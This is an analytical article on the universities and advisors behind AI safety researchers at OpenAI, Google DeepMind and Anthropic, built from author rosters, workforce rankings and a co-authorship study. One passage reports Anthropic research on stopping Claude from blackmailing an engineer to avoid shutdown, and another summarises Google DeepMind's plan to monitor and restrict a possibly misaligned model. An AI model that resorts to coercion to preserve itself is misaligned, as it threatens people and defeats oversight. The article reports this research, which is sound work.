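Three of the 14 people in the advisor table joined a lab where one of their advisors is known to have held a job or advisory post, either earlier or at the time. Schulman and Achiam joined OpenAI, where Abbeel was an adviser and then an employee. Burns also joined OpenAI, where Steinhardt had been a postdoc. Public biographies show no such tie for the other 11.

The number could be higher than three, since a professor can recommend a student to any lab. Steinhardt wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Amodei and Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic, where Steinhardt's student Jones went on to work. Steinhardt could easily have introduced Jones to them, but there is no public evidence that he did.

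Some introductions may not have involved advisors. Deep Ganguli says he was the founding research director of Stanford HAI before he started Anthropic's societal impacts team. Durmus joined that team after her Stanford postdoc. Ganguli could have known her or her colleagues from Stanford, but neither he nor Durmus has said how she got the job.

Alumni who had direct contact with a lab don't always end up there, either. Mu spent part of his doctorate at DeepMind and then joined Anthropic. Dragan moved to Google DeepMind, but her students don't seem to have followed her there.

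### Comparisons that would separate the three

To separate selection from the other two explanations, researchers would need to compare students who were equally concerned about AI risk at the start but ended up in different groups. Ideally, a department would use admissions records to compare applicants who narrowly got into CHAI or Steinhardt's group with those who narrowly missed and studied elsewhere. If both sets later took safety jobs at the same rate, the advisors probably had little effect on whether students entered the field.

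The Buterin fellowships allow a rougher comparison using public information, because the Future of Life Institute chose every fellow for an interest in AI safety. Two of the six Berkeley fellows were at labs by April 2025. If the other nine fellows had joined labs at the same rate, three would have been there by then. A count close to three would suggest that selection explains the Berkeley fellows' moves to labs, while zero would suggest that being at Berkeley helped. With only 15 people, though, either result could be due to chance.

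Separating training from introductions requires knowing when an advisor joined a lab. Training should help students at every lab, while an introduction should mostly help at the advisor's own. Researchers could measure this as follows:

effect of introductions = (A₂ − A₁) − (B₂ − B₁)

A₁ and A₂ are the shares of the advisor's students who went to that lab before and after the advisor joined it. B₁ and B₂ are the same shares for students of similar professors who never worked there. If the advisor's share rises from 10% to 40% while the comparison group's rises from 10% to 20%, the estimated effect is 30 − 10 = 20 percentage points. Subtracting the comparison group's rise accounts for the lab hiring more people from both groups anyway.

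Dragan is the obvious case for testing what an advisor changes, because she was at Google DeepMind by August 2024 and her students can be compared with those of other CHAI advisors. So far there are too few students to draw a conclusion.

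## Berkeley and Stanford against other universities as the teams grew, 2023 to 2026

To compare Berkeley and Stanford with other universities, this section returns from advisors' alumni to the labs' own author lists, using four papers published between 2023 and 2026 that together cover all three labs. The lists show more Berkeley-trained researchers at Google DeepMind than before, but they don't establish whether the two universities' share rose or fell at OpenAI and Anthropic.

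### The later author lists

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) has 12 authors, all at OpenAI, who describe it as a project by part of the Superalignment team. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety plan, has 30 authors. One of them, Vladimir Mikulik, had left Google DeepMind by the time the paper came out, so only the other 29 are counted here.

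Anthropic's two rosters date from May 2026. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), an alignment paper, has 11 authors. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), an interpretability paper, has 20.

None of these author lists gives degrees. The table uses the training that other public sources confirm and keeps everyone else in the denominator.

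| Roster | People | Core count | Wide count | Trained elsewhere or no doctorate | Not confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Burns and colleagues, December 2023 | 12 | 2 (17–83%) | 2 (17–83%) | 2 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind, Shah and colleagues, April 2025 | 29 | 3 (10–83%) | 3 (10–83%) | 5 | 21 |
| Anthropic alignment, Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026 | 11 | 0 (0–64%) | 1 (9–73%) | 3 | 7 |
| Anthropic interpretability, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, May 2026 | 20 | 0 (0–100%) | 0 (0–100%) | 0 | 20 |

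The two at OpenAI are Collin Burns, who left his Berkeley doctorate unfinished, and Ilya Sutskever, who counts only because of his two-month Stanford postdoc. Without Sutskever, the minimum is one of 12, or 8%. The three at Google DeepMind are Rohin Shah, Scott Emmons and Alex Turner, all from CHAI. The one at Anthropic is Sam Bowman, who has a Stanford doctorate in linguistics.

The upper ends of these ranges are very unlikely, and the last row says nothing about the share at all.

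A longer Anthropic author list doesn't help much. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) cites a 2025 paper on how cheating in training can lead to wider misbehaviour, and lists its 22 authors. Bowman is again the only one in the wide count, and 18 are unconfirmed. The citation doesn't give employers either, so some of the 22 may not have worked at Anthropic.

Two papers from the same group can also give quite different team rosters. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an Anthropic interpretability paper from July 2026, has 16 authors, according to slides by Ruiqi Liang (2026). Only seven of them (44%) were also listed on the company's interpretability paper from two months earlier.

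### Changes since the early rosters

At OpenAI, the confirmed core count was one of eight in 2019, one of 18 in March 2022 and two of 12 in December 2023. The number of unconfirmed people is large enough to reverse either the initial fall in share or the later rise. Three of the eight unconfirmed authors in 2023 would have to come from Berkeley or Stanford for the wide count to match its 2019 minimum of 38%.

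Only Jan Leike and Jeffrey Wu were on both the 2022 and the 2023 papers. The Berkeley connection had also changed. Christiano came to OpenAI from a theory group, while Burns came from machine learning and had already published on the problem his new team was formed to solve.

Google DeepMind shows the clearest change. Its 2018 paper on reward modelling has six authors, none with a confirmed tie to either university, while three of the 29 authors in 2025 have one. The possible shares for the two years still overlap, because two of the 2018 authors' backgrounds are uncertain. But Berkeley's role had clearly grown, since Shah, Emmons and Turner all arrived after 2018 and Shah was running the team.

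Marcus Hutter's former students made up half of the 2018 authors. By the 2025 paper, Leike had left, and Shane Legg and Tom Everitt were two of 29 authors, or about 7%. The share would return to half only if many of the authors whose doctoral backgrounds are unconfirmed were also Hutter's students.

Three of 29 may not be an unusual number, though. Two of the three, Shah and Emmons, have finished Berkeley doctorates. About 4% of people with an American doctorate in computer science earned it at Berkeley or Stanford, so 29 people picked at random from that group would have a 32% chance of including at least two such graduates. If two of the 21 unconfirmed authors were also such graduates, the total would be four, and the chance of getting at least that many would be below 3%. The evidence on whether Google DeepMind favoured the two universities therefore depends on where a couple of people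 got their doctorates. The calculation also overstates the probability of a chance result, because some of the 29 have foreign doctorates or none.

Stanford physicists dominated Anthropic's wide count for the 2021 papers, but none of the five people in that count is an author of either 2026 paper. A founder such as Jared Kaplan can still work at the company without signing its papers. None of the 20 interpretability authors of 2026 is listed on the 2021 interpretability paper. To match the earlier minimums, two of the seven unconfirmed alignment authors and four of the 20 interpretability authors would need a Berkeley or Stanford background. Both are quite possible.

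### Researchers who moved between the labs

Some researchers have worked at more than one of the labs, so the labs' rosters can't be treated as separate groups. Leike contributed to the 2017 paper on human preferences while at DeepMind, to OpenAI's papers of 2022 and 2023, and to Anthropic's in 2026. Adding the rosters together would count him several times and credit the Australian National University, where he trained, with several safety researchers instead of one.

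Four of the eight people who wrote OpenAI's 2019 paper on GPT-2 went to Anthropic. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown helped found the company, and Wu and Daniel Ziegler co-wrote its 2026 interpretability paper.

At least four of the 12 people on OpenAI's 2023 roster (33%) had left by May 2026. Burns, Leike and Wu moved to Anthropic, and Sutskever left to start another company. This is close to the turnover in the company as a whole. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, reported figures from the venture capital firm SignalFire on employees hired over the previous two years. OpenAI had kept 67% of them, DeepMind 78% and Anthropic 80%.

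SignalFire also found that engineers at OpenAI were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than the reverse. For DeepMind, the ratio was almost 11 to one. These figures cover all kinds of engineers, but if safety researchers moved in the same direction, a university whose alumni joined OpenAI in 2020 would later have had alumni at Anthropic even if Anthropic hadn't recruited there. Nolan also reports that Google DeepMind holds some researchers to non-compete clauses of six to 12 months on full pay. Researchers work for no lab during that period, so a count of alumni by employer can easily list them under the wrong one.

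### New York University and the other rivals

The four rosters and the 2025 Anthropic paper together name 83 different people. Public sources confirm the educational background of 17 (20%). Fifteen of these did doctoral study, and two, Chris Olah and Neel Nanda, did not.

| University | Doctoral study | Other ties | How they reached a lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley | Burns, Shah, Emmons | Turner (postdoc) | Safety research as students, mostly at CHAI |
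| New York University | Pavel Izmailov, Amanda Askell, Ethan Perez | Bowman (professor) | Machine learning, philosophy and Bowman's group |
| Australian National University | Leike, Everitt | None found | Hutter's theory of ideal agents |
| Stanford | Bowman | Sutskever (short postdoc) | Language research, then a faculty job in New York |
| Carnegie Mellon | Anca Dragan | None found | Robotics, then a Berkeley professorship |
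| Harvard | Victoria Krakovna | None found | Statistics, and helping to found the Future of Life Institute |
| Toronto | Sutskever | Olah (about a year as an undergraduate) | Neural networks under Geoffrey Hinton |
| Cambridge | None confirmed | Nanda (mathematics degree) | Anthropic, then Google DeepMind |
| Oxford | None confirmed | Leike (postdoc) | The Future of Humanity Institute |
| MIT | None confirmed | None confirmed | None confirmed |

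The other three doctorates come from Lugano (Legg), Oregon State (Turner) and North Carolina State (Alex Cloud).

New York University ties with Berkeley at three alumni. Its total is more surprising because Berkeley has a centre for AI safety whose alumni are easy to trace, so a search is more likely to find them. New York University had no such centre when Askell studied there, and its three alumni came by unrelated routes. According to OpenAI's *Weak to Strong Generalization* (2024), Izmailov defended his doctorate in 2023 under Andrew Gordon Wilson and joined the Superalignment team to work on generalization and interpretability. Perez worked with Bowman, and Askell's doctorate was in philosophy.

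Those three also show why a list of universities is a poor guide to what people had learned. Nearly everyone listed from Berkeley on these rosters studied AI safety or something close to it, but someone listed from New York University could have studied almost any subject.

MIT's empty row probably reflects missing information more than MIT's importance. Christiano, Steinhardt and Brown all studied there, but as undergraduates, so they don't count toward its row. Oxford and Cambridge may also be undercounted, particularly at Google DeepMind, which developed in London, about an hour from both.

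### What the newer work required

The subjects of these papers give some idea of whom the labs needed. Burns and colleagues wanted to know whether people could supervise a model more capable than they are. They had no such model, so they let a weak model supervise a strong one:

1. They trained a small model on correct answers and used it to label new questions, mistakes included.
2. They trained a large model on those flawed labels.
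3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see the best it could do.

Their measure was the share of the gap that the flawed labels closed:

performance gap recovered = (strong model on weak labels − weak model) ÷ (strong model on correct labels − weak model)

If the weak model gets 60% of questions right and the large one gets 80% after training on correct answers, the gap is 20 points. A large model that gets 70% after training on the weak model's labels has recovered half of it. GPT-4 recovered roughly half the gap on language tasks when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised it. An extra training term that favoured confident answers raised the share recovered to nearly 80%. Recovery was poor in the test closest to RLHF, where the models had to predict which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred.

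The experiments used models whose training compute varied by a factor of ten million. No university could have supplied that range, but the methods were ordinary machine learning, which a student could learn in any good department.

Google DeepMind's plan calls for a broader mix of people. Shah and colleagues sort the risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and concentrate on the first two. They propose two defences against misalignment. The first is to train a model to have the right aims. The second assumes that training has failed, so the model is monitored and its access limited, as a company would do with an employee it doesn't trust. They took the second idea from computer security, the field Nicholas Carlini trained in at Berkeley.

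At Anthropic, Kutasov and colleagues tried to stop Claude from doing things like blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar situations reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Rewriting the examples so that Claude explained its ethical reasons reduced the rate to about 3%. A set of conversations in which the user faced the dilemma and Claude gave advice worked as well as a set 28 times its size. Most of the gain came from having Claude revise its own answers against Anthropic's written principles.

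That project requires patience with data and a sense of what a good answer looks like. Askell, the philosopher, is a co-author. It is hard to name a doctoral programme that would naturally prepare someone for such work, which is one reason to expect the labs to hire from more universities.

### Authors from training programmes

Fellows and outside researchers further complicate the newer author lists. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) has five authors, and only two of them, John Hughes and Bowman, list Anthropic as their affiliation. The others list a company called Theorem, the British government's AI Security Institute, and MATS. Aengus Lynch, the first author, did the work as an Anthropic fellow but lists Theorem.

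Bowman is the only one of the paper's five authors with confirmed Stanford training, and one of two who are Anthropic staff. The wide count's minimum is therefore 50% if only those two count as staff, or 20% if all five do.

A fellow may have a doctorate, be partway through one or never have started. MATS pairs participants with mentors who often work at the labs, and participants can go on to work at one, as Erik Jenner did after starting his doctorate at Berkeley. The programme began as a project of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, but taking part doesn't make someone a Stanford doctoral student. The counts list Jenner under Berkeley and leave out MATS, though MATS may have helped him just as much in getting hired.

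Nanda and Olah are the best-known people on these rosters without doctorates. Both were established before the fellowships grew. The number of the 66 unconfirmed people who also lack doctorates is unknown, and it affects the comparison with doctorates awarded as much as the universities' names do.

### Rankings of OpenAI's whole workforce

Much larger samples exist for OpenAI as a whole. In January 2026, a chart of where its employees had studied circulated on X, and Business Insider reported on it. Briefly's *New ranking*, a summary of that article, puts Stanford first "by a wide margin", followed by Berkeley, MIT and Carnegie Mellon. Harvard, Cornell and UCLA also ranked highly. The data came from workforce.ai, which analyses online professional profiles.

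An earlier ranking, *OpenAI talent pipelines flow from universities* (Sánchez Baquedano, 2025), also put Stanford and the University of California at the top. It used data from a different company, Harmonic, and listed ten universities, all American. But the University of California has ten campuses, so Berkeley's share of its total is unclear. The January ranking at least counts Berkeley and UCLA separately.

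Neither ranking establishes where safety staff trained, because both combine all degrees and all jobs, and safety staff are too few to affect the result. If 450 of OpenAI's employees had studied at Stanford, the ranking would be the same whether five or 50 of them worked on safety.

The Information estimated that OpenAI had roughly 4,500 employees in July 2026. TrueUp, a site that tracks technology jobs, put the number at 7,000 at about the same time, citing workforce.ai, the source of the January ranking. The higher figure may include contractors, or people who left and never updated their profiles, in which case the ranking partly describes people who don't work at OpenAI.

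The published order allows a rough comparison of rates per graduate. Berkeley has at least as many people at OpenAI as MIT but awarded 44 computer science doctorates in 2024 to MIT's 85, so its number of OpenAI staff per doctorate is at least 85 ÷ 44 = 1.9 times MIT's. For Stanford, which awarded 55 doctorates, the figure is at least 85 ÷ 55 = 1.5 times.

These ratios would be impressive if the employees had doctorates, but most probably don't. Berkeley has more than 30,000 undergraduates and MIT fewer than 5,000. Per undergraduate, Berkeley would be ahead of MIT only if it had over six times as many people at OpenAI, which is doubtful because the two are next to each other in the ranking. The choice of denominator can therefore reverse the order, and neither denominator is right for employees with a mix of degrees.

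### The co-authorship study

Co-authorship is another way to compare universities. *What holds AI safety together?* (2026), by social science doctoral students at Columbia University, maps co-authorship across 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025. The papers have 1,815 authors at 363 institutions.

They chose the papers by hand, starting from landmark papers and following prominent researchers' work. They then checked the collection against four reading lists. In the map of individuals, each paper links every pair of its authors, and the strength of a link depends on the number of authors, n:

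strength of link = 1 ÷ √(n − 1)

The study sets the strength of the link between two people on a paper with n authors at 1 divided by the square root of n − 1. Two people who write a paper alone get a link of strength 1, each pair on a five-author paper gets 0.5, and each pair on a 30-author paper like Google DeepMind's gets only 0.19. But each of the 30 has 29 such links, which add up to 5.4, so the square root reduces the influence of long author lists without removing it. The study attributes the formula to the network scientist Mark Newman, whose original version divides by n − 1 and gives everyone a total of 1 per paper.

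The strength of a link between two institutions is ln(1 + a × b), where a and b are the numbers of authors from each. Five authors from each institution give a strength of 3.3, while nine from one and one from the other give 2.3.

The three labs were the top three publishers of the papers, but universities held most of the top places by eigenvector centrality, a score that is high for institutions whose partners are well connected. The labs ranked much lower because their staff mostly wrote papers with each other.

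Authors with several affiliations made up fewer than 10% of the total but over 60% of the top quarter for betweenness, which measures how often someone lies on the shortest path between two others in the network. Both figures can be right only if that "quarter" contains at most about 300 of the 1,815 authors. Most people probably wrote only one of the papers and tie at zero.

Most of the people with several affiliations had moved in mid-career, as Dragan did, and a minority were graduate students who published at a university and then joined a lab. If that holds for the field, professors and senior researchers connect Berkeley and Stanford to the labs more than new doctoral graduates do, even though the graduates supply more of the staff.

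Readers of the study objected mainly to the choice of papers. One pointed out that MATS alone had contributed to about 185, and that similar programmes could bring the total to 400 or 500. These programmes use mentors from universities and labs, and a fellow may list the university where they are enrolled as their affiliation, which could explain some of the universities' apparent importance. The researchers accepted the point and planned to check how often this happened.

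Another reader objected that the collection reflects what a particular community considers important. One of the four reading lists is CHAI's and another comes from a textbook by Dan Hendrycks, so two of the four have a Berkeley connection, which could easily raise Berkeley's rank. The same reader suggested mapping citations too, since *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* alone has about 5,000. The researchers replied that citations are harder to interpret than shared bylines because people also cite work they disagree with.

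Strauss and colleagues found 795 safety and reliability papers from the six universities they studied and 383 from the five companies. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for such work than any of the universities, including Berkeley and Stanford, so a lab can have the most influence even if it is poorly connected.

The study also classifies papers by affiliation rather than by training, so it counts Shah's Google DeepMind papers under Google DeepMind even though he trained at Berkeley. One commenter noticed that its map places DeepMind close to Berkeley and Anthropic close to Oxford. DeepMind's position is consistent with Shah, Emmons and Dragan moving to Google DeepMind, but a single long paper can also put two institutions close together on such a map.

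### How many safety researchers there are

These rosters are all small because the teams are small. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (March 2026), Olson wrote that the people focused on making AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight".

A more detailed estimate from September 2025 put the whole field of technical AI safety at about 620 full-time researchers in 68 organisations, roughly double the figure for 2022. That included 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, together 14% of the total. The estimate relied on organisations' websites, and a researcher at CHAI replied that his centre had about 18 technical staff, not the estimated ten.

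The figures for the labs look low as well. The four Anthropic author lists from 2025 and 2026 include 53 different people, more than the figure of 40 for Anthropic, although some may be fellows or outsiders. The figure of 15 for OpenAI is close to Kokotajlo's August 2024 estimate of 16, but his estimate covered only people working on AGI safety.

Google DeepMind's roster is the most complete relative to the size of its team. Its AGI safety team had 30 to 50 people in August 2024, so the 29 authors could include more than half of it, although some of them worked elsewhere in the company. OpenAI's 12 authors were about 40% of the roughly 30 people working on AGI safety there before the departures of 2024. Anthropic's 11 alignment authors are probably a much smaller share of its safety staff.

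Headcounts may also become a less reliable measure of how much safety research a lab does. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its AI agents had outperformed human researchers on weak-to-strong training, the problem Burns's team took up in 2023.
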